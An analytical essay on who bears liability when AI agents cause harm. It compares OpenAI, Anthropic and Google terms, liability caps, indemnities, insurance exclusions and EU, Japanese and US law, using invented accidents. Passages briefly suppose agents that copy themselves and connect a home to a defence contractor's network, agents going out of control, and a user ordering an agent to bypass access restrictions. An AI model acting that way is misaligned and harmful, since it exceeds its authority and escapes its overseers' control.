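OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain its rules on agents, including those it calls "dots". OpenAI sets the cap and most of the definitions in a separate agreement with business customers. The quotations below from that agreement come from its May 2025 version. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records a replacement dated 1 January 2026 with the same cap. The other two documents in the table are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025 according to ConductAtlas, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise* (2025), which contains the December 2025 terms for one edition of its workplace assistant. Google has since updated those terms. An indemnity, in the last row, is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay on a legal claim.

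| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No definition; the rules cover "dots and related agentic features" | No definition | "AI agents that perform tasks on your behalf" |
| Customer | "the organization agreeing to these terms" | The person or organisation that accepts the terms | The "Administrator" who creates a team, often for an organisation |
| User | Anyone with an account under the customer's, or who uses the customer's application | The customer's own customers and end users | A member of the team |
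| Output | What the customer receives in return for its input | "responses generated by the Services to Inputs" | "any generated responses" |
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The customer: "You are responsible for actions they take" | The customer, for "all activity under its account" | The customer, for "all actions they perform" |
| Human review | "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" | The customer must judge "where human review is appropriate" | The customer is "solely responsible" for supervising agents |
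| Cap on the vendor's liability | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for indemnities | Left to Google's general terms |
| Vendor's indemnity | Claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property | The same | The same, for listed products |

Google gives the fullest definition of agents. Its terms for Antigravity, a programming tool, describe them as "goal-oriented AI systems or workflows" that act for the user "in a supervised or autonomous manner". A customer therefore cannot argue that an agent acted too independently to count as one. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* even classify Co-Scientist, which generates and explores research proposals, as an "AI Agent".

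The clause on review in Anthropic's business terms covers "Outputs", meaning responses, so it may not cover an action such as deleting a file. But a customer would gain little by arguing this, because the customer is also responsible for all activity under its account.

Vendors have added to these clauses as their products do more. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), European users were responsible for their prompts, and by late 2025 for "all Actions" too. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), customers were to evaluate output with "human review as appropriate". ConductAtlas dates OpenAI's clause on overseeing agents to 30 September 2026.

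### How a missed error becomes the customer's breach

Suppose a warehouse owner emails an insurance broker to renew a fire policy, and the broker's AI agent cancels it by mistake. The warehouse burns down, and the owner loses the €500,000 that the policy would have paid. The owner sues the broker, who wants to recover the money from the agent's vendor.

To claim against the vendor under the contract, the broker must first identify a promise the vendor broke. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate. OpenAI promises only that its services will substantially match their documentation. OpenAI's terms also make customers responsible for "reviewing actions and communications", so the broker is the supervising user even if nobody at the firm was watching. If the broker complains that the agent cancelled the policy, OpenAI can reply that the broker should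 have caught it.

The broker may also have broken the contract, depending on its wording. OpenAI's clause seems to impose a duty, so a broker who let the agent run unsupervised is arguably in breach. Under Anthropic's clause, it is the customer's "responsibility to evaluate" outputs, which could be just a warning that the customer bears the risk.

The difference matters if the warehouse owner sues the vendor as well. OpenAI's customers must indemnify it against third-party claims related to their applications, their content (including output), or use that violates the agreement. The broker could therefore owe indemnity even without breaching the agreement. Anthropic's customers indemnify it for claims related to their inputs and to uses that break its usage policy or certain other restrictions, but failing to review an output is not one of the listed grounds.

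None of these review clauses requires the vendor to make review feasible, although the EU AI Act does require this for high-risk systems. The contracts make the customer responsible for oversight regardless of how the agent works, and Anthropic's own tests of approval prompts suggest that people miss most of the dangerous commands.

### A €500,000 loss and a €24,000 cap

If the broker pays €2,000 a month, twelve months' fees come to €24,000. That is 4.8% of the loss, and the broker bears the other €476,000.

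Even €24,000 is optimistic. The table assumes that the vendor was at fault, which the broker would have to prove. OpenAI and Anthropic also generally exclude indirect losses, and what the broker owes its own client might well count as one. The broker could recover even less for beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts none.

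| What happened | Most the vendor would owe | What the broker bears |
|---|---|---|
| The loss counts as direct | €24,000 | €476,000 |
| The broker became a customer only three months earlier | €6,000 | €494,000 |
| The loss counts as indirect | Nothing | €500,000 |
| The agent was a beta service | $1,000 from Anthropic, nothing from OpenAI | Almost everything |
| The vendor was grossly negligent | €500,000 from OpenAI; €24,000 from Anthropic, unless the law overrides its cap | Nothing, or €476,000 |
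| The claim is instead that the agent's text infringed a copyright | €500,000, if no exclusion applies | Nothing |

As the last row shows, the indemnity is generous, but it covers a kind of harm that has little to do with autonomy. It may also be less reliable for agents than for chatbots. OpenAI withdraws its indemnity for output if the customer combined the output with another company's products or ignored relevant safety features. Anthropic also excludes combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from them. Agents work by using other companies' software, so vendors will often be able to invoke these combination exclusions.

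The caps limit what each side owes the other, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic applies its cap to indemnities. If the warehouse owner won €500,000 from OpenAI directly, OpenAI could try to recover all of it from the broker, while the broker's claim against OpenAI would normally be capped at €24,000. A court might refuse to apply the indemnity to losses caused by OpenAI's own carelessness, since many legal systems require clear wording for that.

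### Insurers' exclusions

The broker would probably turn to its insurer for the remaining €476,000. A professional indemnity policy that does not mention AI may cover an agent's mistake much as it covers a clerk's. Some insurers have started to exclude such claims. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell separate cover for AI errors.

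These exclusions also depend on how they define AI. An exclusion limited to generative AI would apply to an agent built on a language model but not to a script that cancels policies by fixed rules, even if both cancelled the same policy. Some policies may not include such an exclusion, so a broker has to read its own. If the broker has no cover and cannot pay, the warehouse owner bears the loss despite never having agreed to any of these terms.

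### The same product on different consumer terms

Consumers get different liability terms depending on where they live. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, the company remains liable for death or injury caused by its negligence, and users keep their statutory rights. For most other countries, Anthropic excludes liability as far as the law allows. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also cover Britain.

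| | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic, Europe | Anthropic, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | The user is responsible, under the *Service terms* | The user is responsible for "all Actions" | The same |
| Review | "human review as appropriate" | No reliance on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy" | The same |
| Cap | No fixed sum for consumers | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
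| Consumer must indemnify the vendor | No | No | Yes, including for claims about the agent's actions |

Google's general terms limit its liability to $200 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, according to Terms.Law (2026).

Anthropic's instruction to confirm the accuracy of actions makes sense for an agent that asks before it acts. If the agent sends an email without asking, its user can only discover any mistakes afterward.

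The most exposed user may be a very small business on a consumer account. OpenAI's European terms include an addendum for business use that caps the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater, and requires businesses to indemnify it. A self-employed recruiter who ranks candidates with a free account could recover at most $100. The recruiter would also be breaking the contract, because OpenAI forbids using output about a person for employment decisions. The recruiter may also become the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act by giving the assistant the purpose of ranking candidates.

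### What a contract cannot change

The warehouse owner has no contract with the vendor, so the €24,000 cap does not limit the owner's claim against the vendor. The owner still needs a legal basis for that claim, and in negligence the vendor may not owe a duty of care to a stranger whose insurance depended on the customer's agent.

The EU's Product Liability Directive bars a manufacturer from using a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. Anthropic's business terms apply the cap to "strict product liability", but only as far as the law permits, so the cap would not reduce an injured person's claim under the Directive. The Directive would not help the warehouse owner, whose loss is purely financial.

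Companies may still agree among themselves who finally pays. For example, the Directive expressly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree to waive its right to recover compensation from that company. The victim can still claim against both.

A contract also cannot remove a company's duties under the AI Act. If a vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, an authority can fine it for a design that nobody can oversee, even if every customer has promised to provide oversight. But a vendor's terms can influence who becomes the provider, because they help establish the system's intended purpose. OpenAI states that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. In the same document, it sets rules for ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise "independent professional judgment" in decisions about patients. Under the European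 Commission's draft guidelines, a provider should exclude a high-risk use consistently, and an authority could reasonably ask whether OpenAI has done so.

Consumers have stronger protection under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, which says that a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that exclude liability for a consumer's death or injury. A court could strike down a clause that made a consumer responsible for everything an agent did, including things the consumer had forbidden, though that would depend on the whole contract.

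Businesses have less protection. English law requires many limits on liability in a company's standard terms to be reasonable, even when the customer is another business. Anthropic's British business customers may be unable to rely on this rule, because its terms are governed by Irish law and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin.

### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

The AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it (Article 25(4)). The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

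A company that builds a hiring tool on a commercial language model has to show that the tool is accurate and that people can oversee it. To do this, it may need test results or warning of updates from the model provider. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* do not list such assistance, and they prohibit reverse engineering. The company would probably need a further agreement, although the Act separately requires model providers to give documentation to companies that build on their models.

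Article 25(4) covers the information a supplier must give the provider but not the supplier's financial liability, so a supplier could hand over every document the provider needs and still cap that liability at a year's fees.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may recommend model terms for these agreements. Under the Act, the office has no obligation or deadline to write them, and companies do not have to use them. The requirement for written agreements will not apply until the other high-risk rules do.

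### What customers manage to negotiate

There is little public evidence because negotiated contracts are usually confidential. According to March 2025 figures from the contract-rating company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, cited in State of AI, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, typically at twelve months' fees, and 33% offer an intellectual property indemnity as a standard term. These figures describe what vendors offer before negotiation.

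Contracts with the United States government show some of what a powerful customer can negotiate. Anthropic adapted some clauses for federal buyers, for example by limiting certain duties to compliance with federal law, but kept the clause on reviewing outputs. OpenAI accepted stricter limits on its use of data than those in its public terms of May 2025, but federal customers remained responsible for all activity under their accounts. Two contracts are limited evidence, but if the federal government did not shift responsibility for outputs to the vendor, a broker paying €2,000 a month is unlikely to do so.

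If a vendor is its customer's agent in the older legal sense, as Workday allegedly was for employers, it would owe the customer duties of loyalty. Loyal Agents, a comparison of AI companies' terms, notes that OpenAI's business agreement expressly rules out such a relationship. Clauses like this are common, but courts can look past them to how the parties behave.

### Control of the use and knowledge of the model

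Vendors argue that the customer controls how an agent is used. OpenAI says the customer decides "what access, authority, and instructions" to give it. A vendor cannot know whether a customer's agent is sorting newsletters or cancelling fire policies, and it charges the same for either. If it had to cover a €500,000 loss for a customer paying €24,000 a year, it would have to raise its prices for everyone, including customers whose agents can do little harm. The broker knows what a lapsed policy could cost and could have required a clerk to approve every cancellation.

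Customers can reply that they cannot inspect the model. They did not choose its training data, they are not allowed to reverse engineer it, and the vendor can change it after they have tested it. OpenAI gives business customers independent audit reports on request, but these cover security, not how often an agent misreads an email. The vendor also sees errors across many customers, so it can more easily notice patterns and spread the cost.

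Vendors already accept part of this reply for copyright. Google Cloud covers claims over both its training data and generated output. This makes sense because customers had no say in how Google trained its models, but they had no say in the models' other weaknesses either. Vendors could answer that a copyright claim is easier to price than the many kinds of harm an agent might do.

Each argument holds for a different kind of error. If the broker gave the agent permission to cancel policies when it only needed to answer questions, the broker should bear most of the loss. If the agent had worked reliably until an update made it confuse renewals with cancellations, the case for making the vendor pay is much stronger. The standard terms cap the vendor's liability at the same amount in both cases, unless its conduct was bad enough for an exception. A contract that divided the loss by its cause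 would be fairer, but only if the broker could find out what the update had changed, which would require a right to see the vendor's test results.

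## One accident under all the definitions

The following accident is invented. A software firm builds an agent that manages apartment buildings, using a language model that another company trained. A corporate landlord runs the agent in one building and assigns one employee to watch the agent's log and switch the agent off if necessary.

On a freezing Friday night in January 2028, the agent wrongly classifies a flat as empty and shuts off the heating. The tenant, who has a lung disease, falls seriously ill and loses €60,000 in treatment costs and earnings. The agent also deletes the only copies of the tenant's private photographs from the building's app. Finally, it orders a €40,000 boiler that the landlord did not want, from a supplier with no reason to suspect a mistake. The employee discovers all this on Monday. The landlord's contract caps the software firm's liability at €12,000.

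In most countries, the tenant could probably sue the landlord under the lease, because a landlord who lets a heated flat usually has to keep it heated. That claim does not depend on any definition of AI, so it is not in the table.

### Who pays under each text

| Body of law | Definition that applies | Who answers first | Who is left out | Loss left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and ISO/IEC standards | An AI system; highly autonomous for the OECD, only automated for ISO/IEC | Nobody, because the standards impose no duties | Everyone | All three |
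| China's Implementation Opinions | An agent that perceives, decides and acts autonomously | Unclear: the firm must respect the user's authority, but the landlord has the final say | The model company and the employee | All three, unless another law helps |
| EU AI Act | An AI system, probably not high-risk | The model company, for its model's general risks | The landlord, the employee and largely the software firm | All three |
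| EU Product Liability Directive | Software as a product | The software firm, with the model company if the model was defective | The landlord and the employee | The boiler |
| Japan's guidance | Substitutive AI if it is reliable enough for the job, otherwise assistive | Usually the landlord | Probably the model company | The boiler, and the tenant's losses if everyone took reasonable care |
| British driving law, by analogy | A system that is safe to leave unwatched, or one that is not | An insurer, which can then pursue whoever was at fault | The employee, if nobody had to watch | The boiler and perhaps the photographs |
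| California's AB 316 and negligence law | AI that a defendant "developed, modified, or used" | Whoever was careless, in no fixed order | Anyone who took reasonable care | Everything, if nobody could have foreseen the errors |
| AI LEAD Act (a bill) | An AI system as a product | The software firm, as developer | The landlord, if the court dismisses it from the case | Possibly the boiler |
| American electronic contract law | An electronic agent, meaning a tool | The landlord, who owes the supplier €40,000 | The software firm and the model company | The tenant's losses, which this law does not cover |
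| The software firm's contract | A service whose customer is responsible for what the agent does | The landlord | The tenant, who never agreed to it | All but €12,000 of the landlord's losses |

The landlord's final bill varies greatly by jurisdiction. In the EU, the software firm owes the tenant the €60,000, and the cap does not affect that claim. The landlord pays for the boiler and recovers at most €12,000, so it bears at least €28,000. It could bear more if its supervision was careless and the firm makes it share the tenant's compensation. In Japan, if the tenant sues only the landlord and wins, the landlord pays €100,000 in total. Even if the firm broke their contract, the landlord recovers only €12,000 and bears €88,000. The €60,000 difference arises mainly because software sold on its own is a product in the EU but not in Japan.

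Even where the law covers the photographs, the tenant could win that part of the case and receive almost nothing. The photographs have no market price, and whether the tenant can claim for the distress of losing them depends on national law.

The entry for the AI Act depends on whether the agent counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of heating, which probably means networks that serve many buildings, not the controls of one. If an authority decided that the list also covered a single building's controls, the landlord would have had to give the employee enough time and support to oversee the agent, and leaving it unwatched for a weekend would be hard to defend.

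### Changing one fact at a time

If the employee had approved every step the agent took, the landlord's position would be worse under most of these texts. In Japan, the agent would look like assistive AI, so the landlord would owe the same care as without it and be responsible for the employee's mistake. In California, the software firm could present the approvals as evidence of the landlord's fault. The landlord would also find it harder to get out of the boiler contract, because one of its own staff had agreed to the purchase. Under the EU's product rules, the tenant would still recover the full €60,000, since a third party's carelessness does not reduce the award. The agent's classification under the AI Act would not change either. The approvals might not have prevented the accident, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught few dangerous commands.

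Suppose instead that the landlord had connected the agent to the tenants' photo storage and to a purchasing account, without the software firm's knowledge. If connecting the storage was a substantial modification, the landlord would be liable as the manufacturer for the photographs under the EU's product rules. The software firm would still be liable for the illness, because the heating controls worked as before. The AI LEAD Act could divide the claims in a similar way. The landlord might not even recover its €12,000, because the firm could argue that it never supplied an agent that buys boilers. Under the AI Act, the landlord would become a provider only if the new tools gave the agent a high-risk purpose, such as checking applicants' creditworthiness.

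If the tenant had bought the agent and run it at home, there would be no landlord to sue over it. The AI Act would not treat the tenant as a deployer, and nobody would have to supervise the agent. In the EU, the tenant could still claim against the software firm, but a court could reduce the €60,000 because the carelessness of leaving the agent unsupervised would now be the tenant's own. As a consumer, the tenant could probably cancel the boiler order, and a court might also refuse to enforce the €12,000 cap.

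An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change, would make little difference to the tenant in the EU, because the software firm sold the finished product and is liable for defects in the free components it used. But if volunteers had published the model outside any commercial activity, the Product Liability Directive would not apply to them, and the firm would probably have to pay the whole bill itself. It is less clear whether a company that gives its model away to attract paying customers is acting commercially. Japan's guidance leaves this case open.

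In the last version of the accident, the agent creates a second agent to reduce the energy bill, and the second agent shuts off the heating. If both are part of the software firm's product, responsibility hardly changes, because the second agent's behaviour is still the product's behaviour. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* separates this kind of delegation, which one provider controls, from interactions between different organisations' agents. If the landlord's agent had instead agreed with an energy company's agent to use less heat that night, each might have behaved sensibly on the information it had. The EU's code of practice for model providers recognises risks that arise only between agents, but Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it leaves open whether model providers are responsible for them.

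Proof also becomes harder. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve their slow home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents, and one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was behind the one that authorised the connection.

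### Design, use, control and monitoring

Under all of these texts, only a person or a company can be made to pay. Baker McKenzie (2026) expects American courts and regulators to generally hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible. Most of the texts cover the building agent without requiring a particular level of autonomy. The texts differ in what connects a person to the harm, and the changed facts make these differences easier to see.

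- **Design:** The AI LEAD Act and the EU's test of defect look at how the firm built the agent. A firm whose agent can turn off the heating in an occupied flat is exposed even if the landlord supervised it badly.
- **Use:** The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on the agent's purpose. Electronic contract law and vendor terms make the business that uses the agent responsible for its purchases.
- **Control:** The EU's product rules keep the manufacturer responsible while it can still update the software. The landlord's new tools mattered because the firm did not control them.
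- **Monitoring:** British driving law depends on whether anyone has to watch, and Japan's guidance largely on whether the user may rely on the system without checking each result. The employee's approvals therefore made the most difference in Japan.

A court applying negligence law can consider all four items on this list. This makes the law flexible, but neither the landlord nor the firm can know its share of responsibility in advance. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology, records support for assigning responsibility beforehand, for example by making one company strictly liable for each stage from setting up the model to deployment. Each company could then price its risk, although the companies might dispute which stage had failed.

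### The gaps

1. **Nobody was careless.** If the error was unforeseeable, a tenant who has to prove negligence may recover nothing. The EU's product rules help against the software firm but not against the landlord.
2. **The software firm is bankrupt.** The landlord is not a manufacturer, and nobody has to insure the agent. The tenant would depend on the lease, or on proving that the model was defective or the landlord careless.
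3. **The boiler.** The seller did nothing wrong, the landlord gave no such order, and the firm's contract limits what it owes. None of the injury rules clearly covers this loss.
4. **The photographs.** Few of the texts cover them, and a court may put a low value on them.
5. **An ordinary agent can run unwatched.** The AI Act's oversight duties probably do not apply to this one.
6. **The employee has no protection.** The landlord may still blame the employee for the weekend, because the employee has no immunity like that of a user-in-charge in a British car.
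7. **The model company is hard to reach.** It has no contract with the tenant or the landlord. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the remaining gaps especially serious for model developers.
8. **Agents that leave no record.** Outside the high-risk rules, the AI Act does not require logs that show which agent created another or on whose behalf it acted.

Governments have not agreed on how to close these gaps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that go out of control. In Europe, some politicians want to revisit the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps it left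 and the case for a new European approach.

### Tracing each party's contribution

*Operational Agency* proposes a method for courts to use after an accident. Instead of asking what the agent intended, a court would examine three features of it that reveal choices people made:

- the goal it pursued, as evidence of intent;
- the harm it could predict, as evidence of what its developer should have foreseen;
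- its safeguards, as evidence of care.

The court would then draw a graph that links the people, companies and agents involved, and rate the importance of each link. The agents appear in the graph but cannot be liable. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material. If the developer had rewarded the agent for speed and ignored logged warnings of infringement, the court would rate the developer's link to the harm as important and an innocent user's as minor. It would also rate a user's link as important if the user had told the agent to bypass access restrictions.

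Suppose the software firm's records show that it designed the building agent mainly to save energy. They also show that the agent had estimated a 10% chance that someone was at home, and that one in five tenants in such a cold flat would become seriously ill. For safeguards, the paper uses a well-known formula by the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

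*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. The probability here is 10% of one fifth, or 2%, and 2% of €60,000 is €1,200. If keeping the flat at a safe minimum temperature for the weekend would have cost €30, the firm should have built in that minimum.

The landlord would also bear a share of the fault. The paper discusses a lawsuit over SafeRent, a tenant-screening service whose scores allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and argues that a landlord who uses a tool with a foreseeable flaw is itself negligent. Our landlord let an energy-saving agent run unsupervised through a freezing weekend. If a court put 70% of the fault on the firm and 30% on the landlord, their final shares of the €60,000 would be €42,000 and €18,000. The method cannot produce those percentages because it only rates links as heavy,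 moderate or light. A judge or jury would still have to convert the ratings into amounts of money.

In Japan or California, the method would help the tenant most by strengthening the negligence claim against the software firm. It would also help if the second agent had caused the harm and the firm's design had hidden that agent from the landlord. The landlord would still owe €40,000 for the boiler and could recover no more than the cap allows.

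Even perfect records would not solve the method's main problem, which is that it finds no fault when the harm was truly unforeseeable. The paper defends this as protection for developers who act in good faith. It also defines "unforeseeable" narrowly by treating a developer as knowing about any risk that its own system flagged. This is fair to developers, but it leaves the first gap open, because a tenant whose illness nobody could have predicted would still bear the €60,000.

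The records will rarely be perfect. A firm whose agent records little leaves less evidence against itself, so the method could reward poor logging. The paper recommends that legislatures require good records for high-risk systems, but this agent would probably not count as high-risk. It also assumes that courts will appoint technical experts, whose fees could use up much of a €60,000 claim.

### Registering every agent

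A registry would tie each agent to a person or company. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 specialists that August. The agent's user or company would register it with a third party and receive an identifier that works like a number plate. The boiler supplier could see that the agent was registered without learning whose it was, and someone the agent harmed could ask the registry to trace it to its user or company. A separate profile would describe the agent's models, its provider and what it may do.

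A related US bill, S. 5051, would register providers of agents that act for users on online platforms. According to DLA Piper (2026), the American standards agency would identify or develop protocols for giving agents limited permissions that a user can revoke, and for recording what agents do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an agent legally binds its user, so a court would still have to decide whether the landlord owes €40,000.

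In the example, registration would help most with the boiler, because the agent's profile could include a spending limit, much like the certificate that Hacker and Holweg propose for shopping agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes that software check each action against the agent's registered authority before the agent acts. This could also have protected the photographs if the landlord had not authorised deletions. But a spending limit would not have kept the tenant's flat warm, and the identifier would add little because the tenant already knows who runs the building. It would be more useful if a stranger's agent had shut off the heating.

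Checking is optional in the workshop's design, so a supplier that wants the sale could ignore the identifier. Agents can split, copy themselves or merge, so the registry would have to record which agent came from which and what each is allowed to do. People who want to hide would not register their agents unless banks, shops and computing services refused to deal with unregistered ones. A registry that holds more information also reveals more about what people use their agents for.

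Identification does not determine who pays. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes encouraging registration by giving limited liability to those who register, though courts could set it aside in cases of abuse. If that protection applied to the landlord and the limit were low, the tenant could be worse off than with no register.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers the opposite rule, under which a registered person would be accountable for everything the agent does. The tenant would then be sure of having someone to sue, even if nobody was careless. If the landlord were the registered person, it would owe €100,000 plus compensation for the photographs and could recover at most €12,000 from the software firm.

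The most serious objection, which the paper itself raises, is that legal systems rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor avoid. Even strict product liability has exceptions for some unforeseeable events. Users may also be unable to enforce limits on an agent given a very general instruction, such as "go and make a million dollars." The objection is weaker when the liable person is a landlord who profits from the agent and could buy insurance than when it is a tenant who runs one at home. If that tenant were the registered person, the rule would make the victim responsible for the accident.

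Arbel and colleagues also doubt that tracing every action to a human is enough, because people cannot fully control what their agents do. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own but AI systems would run. A court could take the tenant's compensation from the corporation's own money, and the owners could also be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's congress is considering a proposal of this kind, and Delaware introduced a similar one in July 2026. But a landlord could then run its agent through a corporation that owns almost nothing. Unless the law also required minimum capital or insurance, the tenant could win the case and still not collect the €60,000.
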